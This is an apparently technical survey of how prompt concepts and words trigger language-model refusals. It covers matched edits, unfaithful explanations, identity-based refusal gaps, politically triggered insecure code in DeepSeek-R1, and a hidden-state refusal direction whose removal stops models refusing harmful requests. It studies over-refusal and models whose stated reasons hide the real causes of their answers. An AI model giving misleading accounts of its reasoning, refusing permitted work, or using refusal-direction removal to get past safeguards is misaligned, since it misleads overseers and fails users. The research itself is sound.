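Rankings and rules suggest which concepts might change a model's behaviour. Researchers can test these suggestions with matched edits. They change one concept in each of many prompts, keep the rest as similar as possible, and record how often the outcome changes. Both the original and the edited prompt are ones people might send, unlike a prompt with a word deleted.

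### The paired estimate

Suppose a researcher writes each of $n$ prompts in two versions, one with concept $c$ and one without it, and collects $k$ responses to each version. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two versions of prompt $i$ in the share of responses with outcome $Y$. The estimated effect and its standard error are

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = \hat{p}_i(Y \mid c) - \hat{p}_i(Y \mid \neg c), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

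where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

Matched edits can give a very different answer from comparing prompts as users wrote them. For example, suppose a model refuses 40% of questions about drug doses and 5% of other questions. When users say they are nurses, it refuses only 30% of dose questions and still refuses 5% of the others. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, 200 include this statement, and 160 of those are about doses. Of the 800 prompts without it, only 80 are about doses.

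| Refusal rate | Without the statement | With the statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose questions | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Other questions | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| All prompts as users wrote them | 8.5% | 25% | +16.5 points |
| All prompts, each in both versions | 13.4% | 11% | −2.4 points |

In the raw data, the statement that the user is a nurse appears to strongly increase refusals, because nurses ask about doses more often. The edits show that the statement itself slightly reduces refusals. The size of the effect still depends on which prompts are included. Among the 200 prompts in which users said they were nurses, the statement lowers the refusal rate by 8 points, because most of those prompts are about doses.

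Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, since differences between prompts cancel out. Suppose a model refuses half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the concept has no effect. With 200 prompts and one response per version, the standard error is 3 percentage points. With a separate set of 200 prompts for each version, the number of responses would be the same but the standard error would be 5 points.

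The spread of the $d_i$ shows whether the effect is consistent, but some of it is random. With five responses per version and a refusal rate near 50%, chance alone gives the differences a standard deviation of about 32 points. If the observed standard deviation is 35 points, the true effects have a standard deviation of only about 15 points, because the variances add, and $0.35^2 - 0.32^2$ is roughly $0.15^2$. Without this correction, researchers could mistake noise for a concept that raises the refusal rate on some prompts and lowers it on others.

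### Edited questions and stated reasons

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness et al., 2025) uses matched edits to check whether the reasons models give for their answers are the real ones. In its first example, GPT-3.5 was asked whether a man or a woman was better qualified for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

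The full method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, with their current values and plausible alternatives. It also puts each concept into a category, such as identity or behaviour.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept replaced or removed.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. A statistical model estimates how much each edit changes the distribution of answers.
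5. GPT-4o records how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason. The correlation between these rates and the estimated effects is the faithfulness score.

The effect of concept $C$ on question $x$ is

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{C}'$ contains the alternative values and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question after the edit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Like a mean absolute score, it has no direction. With two possible answers, a rise in one answer's probability from 50% to 80% gives 0.19, and so does a fall from 50% to 20%. Researchers who want a list of triggers should therefore keep the differences in probability as well.

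#### Social bias and safety measures

The first test used 30 questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), covering nine kinds of social bias. For each question, the model can choose one of two people on weak evidence or answer "undetermined". In one example, a rich man checks an oven and a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the question is who is generally incompetent.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered "undetermined". When Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. These models had explained their original answers by citing the question's ambiguity, but the question was at least as ambiguous without the wealth. The researchers conclude that the explanations hide the influence of safety measures, which train a model to avoid potentially harmful answers. The edit shows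 that mentioning wealth made these models more cautious. Safety training is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't test this.

When the team swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help in the version where he was rich, and its explanations didn't mention wealth. This bias goes against the usual stereotype, but the team also found biases that match it. Effects in opposite directions would partly cancel in a signed average.

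GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness score, 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is uncertain. The ranking is also a poor guide to which model is safer. Hidden social bias was more common in GPT-3.5, while hidden caution was more pronounced in GPT-4o.

On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, the scores were lower, from 0.30 for Claude to 0.50 for GPT-3.5. In one case, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental status but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Asking a model what triggered its response therefore can't replace measuring the effect by editing the prompt.

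### What pooling gains and what it assumes

Even with 50 responses per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions of a question can be 10 percentage points. Matton and colleagues reduce this error with a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together and uses data on similar concepts to inform each estimate. They assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If gender affects the answers to one hiring question, it probably affects the answers to others, but it may favour the first candidate in one and the second in another.

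A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the true effects in category $K$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau_K$, which the model learns from all the questions. If an edit produces a raw difference $d$ with standard error $s$, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\tau_K^2}{\tau_K^2 + s^2}\,d$$

If a concept has a raw difference of 20 points with a standard error of 10, its pooled estimate is 16 points when effects in the category are typically about 20 points, but 4 when they are typically about 5. The second estimate is smaller because a large difference is more likely to be noise in a category where most concepts have little effect.

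Pooling is a good way to avoid false triggers when it is impractical to collect many responses, but it can hide a rare real one. Suppose that locations almost never affect refusals, but one city does because of a recent attack there. Pooling that city with hundreds of harmless locations will shrink its estimated effect towards zero. Collecting more responses for the city fixes this, because it lowers $s$ and the formula then gives more weight to the raw difference. Researchers should therefore retest the largest raw differences before dismissing them.

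The result also depends on the categories GPT-4o assigns. Putting the city under "places with recent violence" would shrink its estimated effect less. Pooling can't correct a bad edit. If the rewritten questions are consistently longer, all the estimates in a category may share the same error, and their agreement will still count as evidence in the model.

### Changing who the user is

To find out whether a user's identity triggers refusals, researchers can put different biographies before the same request. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, did this with GPT-3.5, using five generated biographies for each identity. For requests to argue a political position, the refusal rates were:

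| Requested position | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal | 68% | 40% |

The model refused more often when the position conflicted with the user's politics. If half the requests involved conservative positions and half involved liberal ones, the average refusal rate would be 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals, which would hide two opposite effects of about 30 points. Similarly, for requests for restricted or illegal information, the user's politics had no significant effect on average (p = 0.18), but the effect varied strongly from one request to another.

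These rates overstate how often identity matters in ordinary use because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some but not all of 22 trial users. This makes effects easier to detect but excludes requests the model always answers.

The evidence for demographic effects is weaker. GPT-3.5 refused women's requests for restricted information more often than men's, but the generated biographies differed in other ways too. Only the women's biographies mentioned gender explicitly. The team also compared two sets of biographies for Black users and two for White users, and refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly between sets for the same race. The gender effect could therefore come from the particular biographies. The political results are more convincing because refusals of political requests didn't differ significantly between sets for the same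 race.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

The user's identity still affects refusals in some newer models, but the topic can matter much more. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), refusal rates for Llama models varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology and race, and by 2 to 6 points with gender, age and education. Race had ten categories, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger by chance with ten groups than with two or three. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of questions about abortion but only 2.5% of questions about Ukraine. The paper also reports that models refused the same question more often when the biography suggested a conservative user.

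A global explanation also has to specify whether a concept such as "Muslim" describes the user or the people the request is about, because a model may respond differently in each case. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) covers the groups that requests target. All the models it tested refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. These results don't show how the models treat Jewish or Muslim users.

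Identity can also affect the quality of an answer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues put biographies before questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate and withheld information more often when the biography suggested less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. A study that counts only refusals would miss the loss of accuracy.

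### Politically sensitive terms and insecure code

A concept can make a response unsafe without making the request harmful. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports such an effect in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model. The security company gave the model 50 ordinary coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt about who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It collected five responses to each task with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 responses per model.

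DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases without trigger words. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the figures give 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

This headline result is weaker than it looks. Each combination had 250 responses. If the baseline did too, and all the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points. Even if none of the phrases had an effect, one or two of the 120 combinations would probably exceed the baseline by at least 8.2 points. Pairing the results by task might reduce the standard error. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, each led to significantly less secure code. This is better evidence, because chance differences would be no more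 likely for politically sensitive terms than for other phrases.

A language model judged the code and was 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person also scored. That sample is too small to show whether the judge erred equally often with and without the sensitive terms.

#### When refusals change the sample

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the coding requests for Falun Gong. These refusals make the security of the remaining code harder to interpret. Suppose half the tasks are difficult and half are easy, and the model writes vulnerable code for 30% of the difficult ones and 10% of the easy ones. Overall, 20% of its code is vulnerable. Now suppose that a trigger makes the model refuse 10% of the difficult tasks and 80% of the easy ones, but doesn't affect the code it writes. The model then refuses 45% of all tasks, and the share of vulnerable code rises to 26% because most of the remaining tasks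 are difficult.

Researchers can detect this by comparing vulnerability rates within each task. They should also report refusals, secure code and insecure code as shares of all responses. In the example, insecure code falls from 20% to 14.5% of all responses, so a developer would see fewer security flaws.

#### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes several attempts to replicate the finding. The first compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a control, using 20 tasks and five responses per task, and found no noticeable difference. A later test with 282 samples per condition, which used a program instead of a language model to check the code, also found no noticeable difference.

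With 100 responses per condition, the first test would detect a rise from 19% to 27% only about 28% of the time. A bigger problem is that the judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without triggers, which leaves little room for an increase and suggests that the two studies measured different things. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, but it leaves the finding without independent support. As gersonkroiz points out, CrowdStrike's report omits many details needed to repeat the experiment.

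Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested a related trigger on newer models. The American defence contractor compared ordinary coding prompts with prompts that said the code was for a US federal agency. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. These percentages have no confidence intervals, and the team could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs because of refusals. Independent replication would be especially useful because Booz Allen also recommends banning Chinese models from US government work.

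The study does include some good controls. One set of prompts asks for the same kind of tool aimed at either China or Russia, such as a detector for Chinese or Russian state hackers. If a model refuses only the China version, helping the US government isn't the reason for the refusal. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". But its chart of refusals on China-related government tasks shows no rate above 80%, so if both describe the same prompts, the models can't have refused every China version.

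Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural and that the published evidence didn't support the causal claims. Another researcher, Lennart Heim, found the study credible but thought the difference was probably small in practice. He also noted that coding agents automatically read text that may name a government agency, such as licence headers. This is a good answer to Olejnik's point about unnatural prompts, since the trigger could appear without anyone typing it. Testing the phrase in a licence header would show whether the effect persists there.

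### Edits that change more than one thing

Adding a phrase to a prompt also changes its length and structure. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that the grammatical parts of a coding request and their positions affect how often open models write insecure code. If adding "for a Uyghur human rights group" has an effect, it could therefore be partly because any phrase in that position would have one. Booz Allen included phrases such as "for a local restaurant" to check for this. It is best to compare the sensitive phrase with several neutral ones of similar form, but Booz Allen's headline figures use the prompt without any phrase as the baseline.

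Some of its longer user descriptions change even more. The description of an American defence engineer also mentions strict security standards and pride in writing "hardened" code, while the neutral description has no security guidance. Any difference in the resulting code could come from this security language, which might make the code more secure and hide a harmful effect of the user's identity. Booz Allen also used a shorter description of a federal agency without the security language, which matches the neutral description better.

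Haq and Saldías tried to separate the effect of a user's stated identity from the effect of how the user writes. They took 2,219 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, such as one about criticism of anarchism, and asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete them. Some prompts said that the user was Black, White or Singaporean. Others gave no identity but put the instruction in standard American English, African American English or Singaporean English. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals, while writing in African American English or Singaporean English reduced them to almost zero. But the answers to prompts in these two dialects were more negative in tone on sensitive topics.

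The stated-identity prompts also gave the user's gender and occupation and asked for help, which the standard English control did not. Haq and Saldías kept those additions the same for all three identities, so comparing Black and White users isolates race better than comparing either with the control. Suppose the refusal rate is 10% without a biography, 16% for a White user and 20% for a Black user. Race then accounts for 4 points of the 10-point increase for the Black user, and the other 6 come from having a biography.

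The dialect results are harder to interpret because the dialect instructions were also more informal. Testing an informal instruction in standard English would show how much of the effect comes from informality. Each dialect also had only one wording. Using it with 2,219 tasks gives a precise estimate of that wording's effect, but not of the dialect's. A better design would use, say, 20 wordings per dialect and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between wordings as well as between tasks.

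An edit can also change too little, as when a researcher removes "kill" but leaves "murder" in the prompt. If a prompt says that a user is 70 and retired, removing only the age leaves a strong clue to it. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails because of correlated concepts and suggest changing several concepts together.

Some differences that come with an identity are part of its effect and should not be removed. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's pattern of refusals for Black, female and younger users was closer to its pattern for liberals. If the model infers politics from race, that inference is part of race's effect. To measure race's total effect, researchers should leave users' politics unstated. To learn whether race matters apart from politics, they should state the same politics in every biography and change only the race. The two experiments can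 give different results, so researchers who call race a trigger should specify which effect they measured.

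## Using an internal direction to rank words by their effect on refusal

Matched edits need many responses for each concept. Testing 71,583 words in 48 prompts, with ten responses to each version, would take more than 34 million responses. Researchers who can read a model's hidden states can instead add a word to a prompt and measure how far the hidden state moves along a refusal direction. This takes less compute because the model doesn't generate any text.

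### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for a set of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless instructions, and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Projecting a hidden state onto $r$ gives the prompt's position along this direction as a single number. Adding $r$ to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga. Removing the direction's influence largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions.

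These interventions don't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and note that the direction could stand for something like harm or danger. In later work, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, but steering the model along any of them has nearly the same effect. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it.

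Trigger words are also hard to identify using $r$ because harmful and harmless instructions differ in vocabulary, topic and intention, all of which contribute to $r$. If a request to build a bomb is far along the direction, the cause could be the word "bomb" or the request as a whole.

### Separating a word's effect from the prompt

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang and colleagues built a direction from single words instead. They took 96 prompts and 24 word pairs, each with one harm-related word and one neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden" or "illegal" and "compass". They appended each word separately to every prompt and recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply. For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, $D_{pw}$ is the difference between the two states. Both versions have an added word, so the difference leaves out the effect of adding a word.

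The team then split each difference into four parts:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with only one number shows how the split works.

| | "bomb" minus "garden" | "illegal" minus "compass" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

The shared part $\mu$ is the overall average, 4. The prompt part $A_p$ is the difference between a prompt's average and the overall average. It is +1 for prompt 1 because both harm words have larger effects in that prompt. The word part $B_w$ is the same difference for a word's average, and it is +0.5 for "bomb". The interaction $I_{pw}$ is the remainder. For "bomb" in prompt 1, it is 6 − 4 − 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so this combination has a larger effect than the sum of the other three parts.

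In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model on which the team developed the method, the shared part made up 30% of the total squared size of the differences, the prompt part 32%, the word part 15% and the interaction 23%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the shared part is twice as large as the word part, so harm words have much in common. But the prompt part and the interaction add up to 55%, so more than half of a harm word's effect on the hidden state depends on the prompt. Averaging over 96 prompts removes this variation from $\mu$, but the word's effect will still vary when it appears in a new prompt. Some of this variation may not matter for refusal, since a hidden state also encodes many other things.

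The shared part is useful only if it applies to new words and prompts. To check this, the team divided the prompts and the word pairs into four groups each, calculated $\mu$ from three groups of each kind, and tested it on the remaining prompts and words. The harm word moved the state further along $\mu$ than its neutral partner did in 95% of these new combinations. Larger movements also correlated with larger increases in refusal, at 0.65 after the team removed each prompt's and each word's average effect. Without this correction, a few prompts that react strongly to everything could produce a correlation by themselves.

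The team repeated the procedure in seven more open models and tested whether each model's own direction affects refusal. Adding 1.5 times $\mu$ to the hidden states raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. When a prompt contained a stray harm word, subtracting the same amount removed 41% to 92% of the extra refusals the word caused. Random vectors of equal size changed refusal by at most 2 points, so the effect depends on the direction of the change, not only its size.

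The direction accounts for only part of over-refusal. Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Subtracting three times $\mu$, a much larger change than a typical harm word makes, lowered the refusal rate by 21.5 points, to 67.1%.

### Scoring the vocabulary

To score words, Zhang and colleagues appended each of 71,583 candidates to 48 harmless OR-Bench prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refuses. A word's score is the average movement along $\mu$:

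$$s(w) = \frac{1}{48\,\sigma}\sum_{p}\bigl[h(p + w) - h(p)\bigr]\cdot\hat{\mu}$$

Here $h(p)$ is the hidden state for the prompt, $h(p+w)$ is the state after adding the word, and $\hat{\mu}$ is the direction scaled to length one. Dividing by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the projections across the hard subset, puts the scores on a common scale.

Scores ranged from −3.82 to +1.05, and 70% were negative. Appending a word therefore usually moved the state slightly away from refusal, so a word's rank is more informative than whether its score is above zero. The highest-scoring words were sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes, such as "infanticide". "Bomb" was lower, at the 97th percentile.

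When the set of prompts stays the same, a word's score depends largely on the word itself. In a second ranking, from a different set of harmless prompts, a simple regression on the model's initial representation of each word, before any context, predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.78. Later layers add the movement along the refusal direction after the model has processed the word, and the word's own hidden state isn't further along that direction. Direct attention to the word contributes only about 1% of the movement. An earlier explanation instead attributed over-refusal to excessive attention to harmful words.

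The team took the ten highest-scoring words from the second ranking and appended them to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. Refusal rates rose to between 26% and 58%, depending on the word. With neutral words, the rates were 2% or less, except for one word at 9%.

This is a large effect, but in 98.6% of the refusals, the reply treated the extra word as part of the request. If someone asks for a summary of an article and adds "pornographic", the model may reasonably take this as a request for a pornographic summary, so refusing isn't necessarily an overreaction to the word. The experiment shows that adding the word causes refusals, but not that it does so independently of how the model interprets the request.

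### Tests on new prompts and other models

A better test of the whole ranking includes words from the middle and bottom as well as the top. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 words for each model: three from each of eight percentile bands, and 16 on which two rankings disagreed. For Qwen3.5-4B, they appended the words to 64 new prompts, half harmful and half harmless, that the model refused about half the time. The change in the probability of refusal increased with each band, from −0.165 in the lowest to +0.367 in the highest.

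For each of the eight models, the table gives the correlation between the words' scores and their measured effects on refusal, first using scores from the model's own ranking and then using scores from Qwen3.5-4B's ranking.

| Model | Highest band minus lowest (points) | Correlation, own ranking | Correlation, Qwen3.5-4B's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 71 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 39 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
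| Qwen3.5-4B | 53 | 0.92 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 39 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4-mini | 57 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

This is strong evidence that the rankings predict refusal for words appended to prompts near the point where the model switches between answering and refusing. The effects are probably smaller for other prompts, because a single word is less likely to change the response when the model is almost certain to answer or refuse.

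A model's own ranking did better in five of the seven comparisons. The gap would probably be smaller for randomly chosen words, since the team deliberately included words on which the rankings disagreed. Across whole vocabularies, the correlation between two models' rankings ranged from 0.29 to 0.81. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because the seven other models' rankings each came from only eight prompts. Still, 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect none, so the models share a small group of strong triggers.

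None of the models has more than 27 billion parameters, all the prompts are in English, and the team turned off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models. A model that reasons first might work out what an ambiguous word means before it answers. The rankings also cover only words at the end of a prompt. For every model, the team's stray harm words raised refusal less in the middle of a prompt than at the end, by at most 21 points compared with up to 49. The scores may therefore exaggerate the effect of words in their usual place within a sentence.

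### The same words in ordinary prompts

The ranking of words depends on the type of prompt. The ranking from 48 refused prompts had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking from 40 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B answers more than 99% of the time. If the two rankings differed only because of noise, their correlation would be about 0.94 or higher, since both were stable. When the team split each set of prompts into two halves, the rankings from the halves had a correlation of 0.95 for the refused prompts, so 48 prompts were enough for a stable ranking, and 0.93 for the harmless ones.

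The table shows the percentile of five words in each ranking.

| Word | In prompts the model refuses | In prompts the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| "shoot" | 91 | 25 |
| "bomb" | 97 | 70 |
| "gun" | 98 | 65 |
| "meth" | 98 | 42 |
| "hack" | 99 | 49 |

"Hack" is therefore among the strongest words in requests that already sound dangerous, but average in ordinary ones. Prompt length could also explain this difference. The refused prompts have 19 words on average, while the answered ones have 90 to 170, so an extra word could have less effect in the answered prompts because there is more text before it. Ranking the words again on short, ordinary prompts would help separate these explanations.

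Movement along the direction also doesn't always lead to refusal. "Proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high in the second ranking, but adding them to prompts didn't change refusal. On the 64 new prompts, the second ranking correlated at 0.55 with the measured effects, compared with 0.92 for the first. The first ranking may not be better for every purpose, because the new prompts were borderline cases and probably more like the refused prompts than like everyday questions.

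Expert guesses were only partly reliable. All 99 harm words the team listed in advance were above the 84th percentile in the first ranking, and 52 were in the top 1%. The team also chose 24 words, from six groups, that they expected to make refusal less likely. None of the groups clearly lowered refusal, and one raised it by 7.5 points. This is a good reason to score the whole vocabulary, because a researcher who tested only those 24 words would have concluded that added words can't lower refusal.

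### From a ranking to one prompt

Zhang and colleagues also tested words already in a request. In harmless OR-Bench prompts, they replaced the highest-scoring content word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusal fell by 5 to 29 points across the eight models. Replacing a word with a score near zero lowered it by only 1 to 5 points.

The usual problem with matched edits is that a synonym can change the request. The team had two other models check whether the original and edited prompts asked for the same thing. One accepted only 33% of the edits to high-scoring words and the other accepted 53%, while both accepted more than 80% of the edits to the comparison words. The headline effects therefore include changes in the request as well as in the wording. Among the edits that both models accepted, refusal still fell by 5 to 20 points, so wording probably matters by itself.

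However, the ranking couldn't predict how much a particular edit would change refusal. The difference between the old and new words' scores had a correlation of only −0.05 to +0.16 with the change in refusal. The movement the edit caused in the prompt's hidden state predicted this change better, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.80. Researchers can therefore use the ranking to decide which word to test first, but they need to measure the effect in each prompt.

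A list of word scores leaves out context that the model's hidden state contains, such as whether "kill" refers to a process or a person. When the model processes a whole prompt, the projection onto the direction also reflects the surrounding words. "Kill" was the top word in both the harmless and the unsafe XSTest prompts, yet an unsafe prompt was further along the direction than a harmless one in 94% to 99.8% of comparisons, depending on the model.

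### Harmless wording learned from harmful examples

Zhang and colleagues didn't test where models' sensitivity to words comes from. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* proposes that harmless wording in the examples developers use for safety training causes over-refusal. In one example, a user asks for help creating a video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The model should refuse, but "Can you help me" and creating a video are harmless. The example doesn't indicate which part of the request justifies the refusal, so the model may learn to associate all of it with refusing.

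The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers, and each one it extracts is a whole request rather than a single word. To extract them, the team had GPT-4o list the harmless events in a harmful training request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and remove the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about accessing the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o refused to answer the new version, the team tried again.

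GPT-4o also wrote three further versions of each cue, progressively less like the original. The team then fine-tuned a model by minimising

$$\alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \text{loss(refusal)} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \text{loss(answer)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the harmful examples get. The table gives the percentage of cues that the model refused. The model was an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything before this training.

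| Version of the cue | Before training | After training, α = 1 | After training, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| One element dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Free to drop anything | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The results for α = 1 are weak evidence for the theory because the model trains only on refusals at that setting, so it could learn to refuse everything without learning any particular cue. The results for α = 0.2 are more informative because the refusal rate falls as the cues become less similar to the training requests. But the trained model also refused many prompts that have little in common with those requests. When the same model was trained with ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, it refused 57% of everyday requests and 96% of grade-school maths problems. The paper suggests that technical words such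 as "inject" and "drop" could explain refusals of database questions, but this doesn't explain the maths problems. The training seems to have made the model refuse very broadly, perhaps in addition to teaching it specific cues.

#### The hidden-state comparison

The team also tested whether the everyday requests that a trained model refuses are similar to the extracted cues. For Llama 2 after training with α = 1, they computed the cosine similarity between each request's hidden state at the last token and that of every cue, averaged over the layers from the 15th onward. They then averaged each request's similarity to its 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest cues. Requests that the model refused were closer to the cues than those it answered.

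This comparison is partly circular. After training, the model refused about 95% of the cues, and a hidden state at the end of a prompt can reflect whether the model is about to refuse. So refused requests could resemble the cues because the model was about to refuse both, even if they had no wording or meaning in common. A fairer test would measure the similarity before safety training and use it to predict later refusals.

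#### Training on matched harmless examples

If harmless cues cause over-refusal, training the model to answer requests that contain them should reduce it. The experiment compared training on 248 harmless examples based on the extracted cues with training on about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the results for the uncensored Llama 3 model as percentages.

| Measure | Before training | With Alpaca examples | With matched examples |
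|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Maths problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| OR-Bench hard subset refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| SORRY-Bench harmful requests not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

Training with the matched examples produced far fewer needless refusals than training with Alpaca, even though there were about 90 times fewer examples. However, the model also failed to refuse more of the harmful requests. The team found a similar trade-off in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models and with reinforcement learning. The paper also claims that refusals of harmless prompts fell below their level before training, but its figures for this training method include no such case. They fell only relative to training with Alpaca, and the model still refused 59% of harmless prompts in the hard subset.

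Another experiment gives some evidence that the examples need to match closely. When the examples were based on cues with one element removed, the model refused 54.6% of everyday requests, almost as many as with Alpaca. This is surprising because the trained model had refused those cues 64% of the time, nearly as often as the originals (71%), which suggests that training on either should help by a similar amount. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the gap is random variation.

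#### Other explanations from training

The responses used in training also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests, so the wording of the training requests can't be the whole explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* compares models trained on the same 256 harmful requests but with different responses. Some responses opened with a stock refusal and then explained the danger, while others gave only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of harmless XSTest questions after training with the stock refusal and 71% without it. It complied with 2% of one set of harmful requests in both cases, but on another set, compliance rose from 2% to 6% without the stock refusal. The harmless cues in the training requests were the same, so the stock refusal probably made the model more likely to rely on them. When the explanations named the specific danger, the model answered 80% of the harmless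 questions.

Lu and colleagues trace over-refusal to how similar the model considers two prompts before safety training begins. Their analysis describes how training on a harmful prompt $x$ affects another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $K$ measures how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters during training. If $K$ is large, teaching the model to refuse $x$ also makes it refuse $x'$. In tests with 25 prompts of each kind, $K$ was high between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes and stayed fairly stable throughout training. On this account, the model already associates "kill a process" with violence before safety training, and the training links that association to refusal.

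The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different solutions. If the model learns misleading cues from the training data, developers can add harmless examples with the same cues. If the similarity is there from the start, developers can first train the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, as Lu and colleagues propose. Building Zhang and colleagues' word rankings at several points during safety training would help test both accounts by showing whether sensitivity to particular words appears during training or only becomes stronger.

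### Fewer refusals without an equal rise in harm

These experiments are good evidence that words affect refusal, but their outcome measures can't show what makes an answer harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* searches replies for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply to a harmful request without one as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if the model says it refuses, even if it then does what the user asked.

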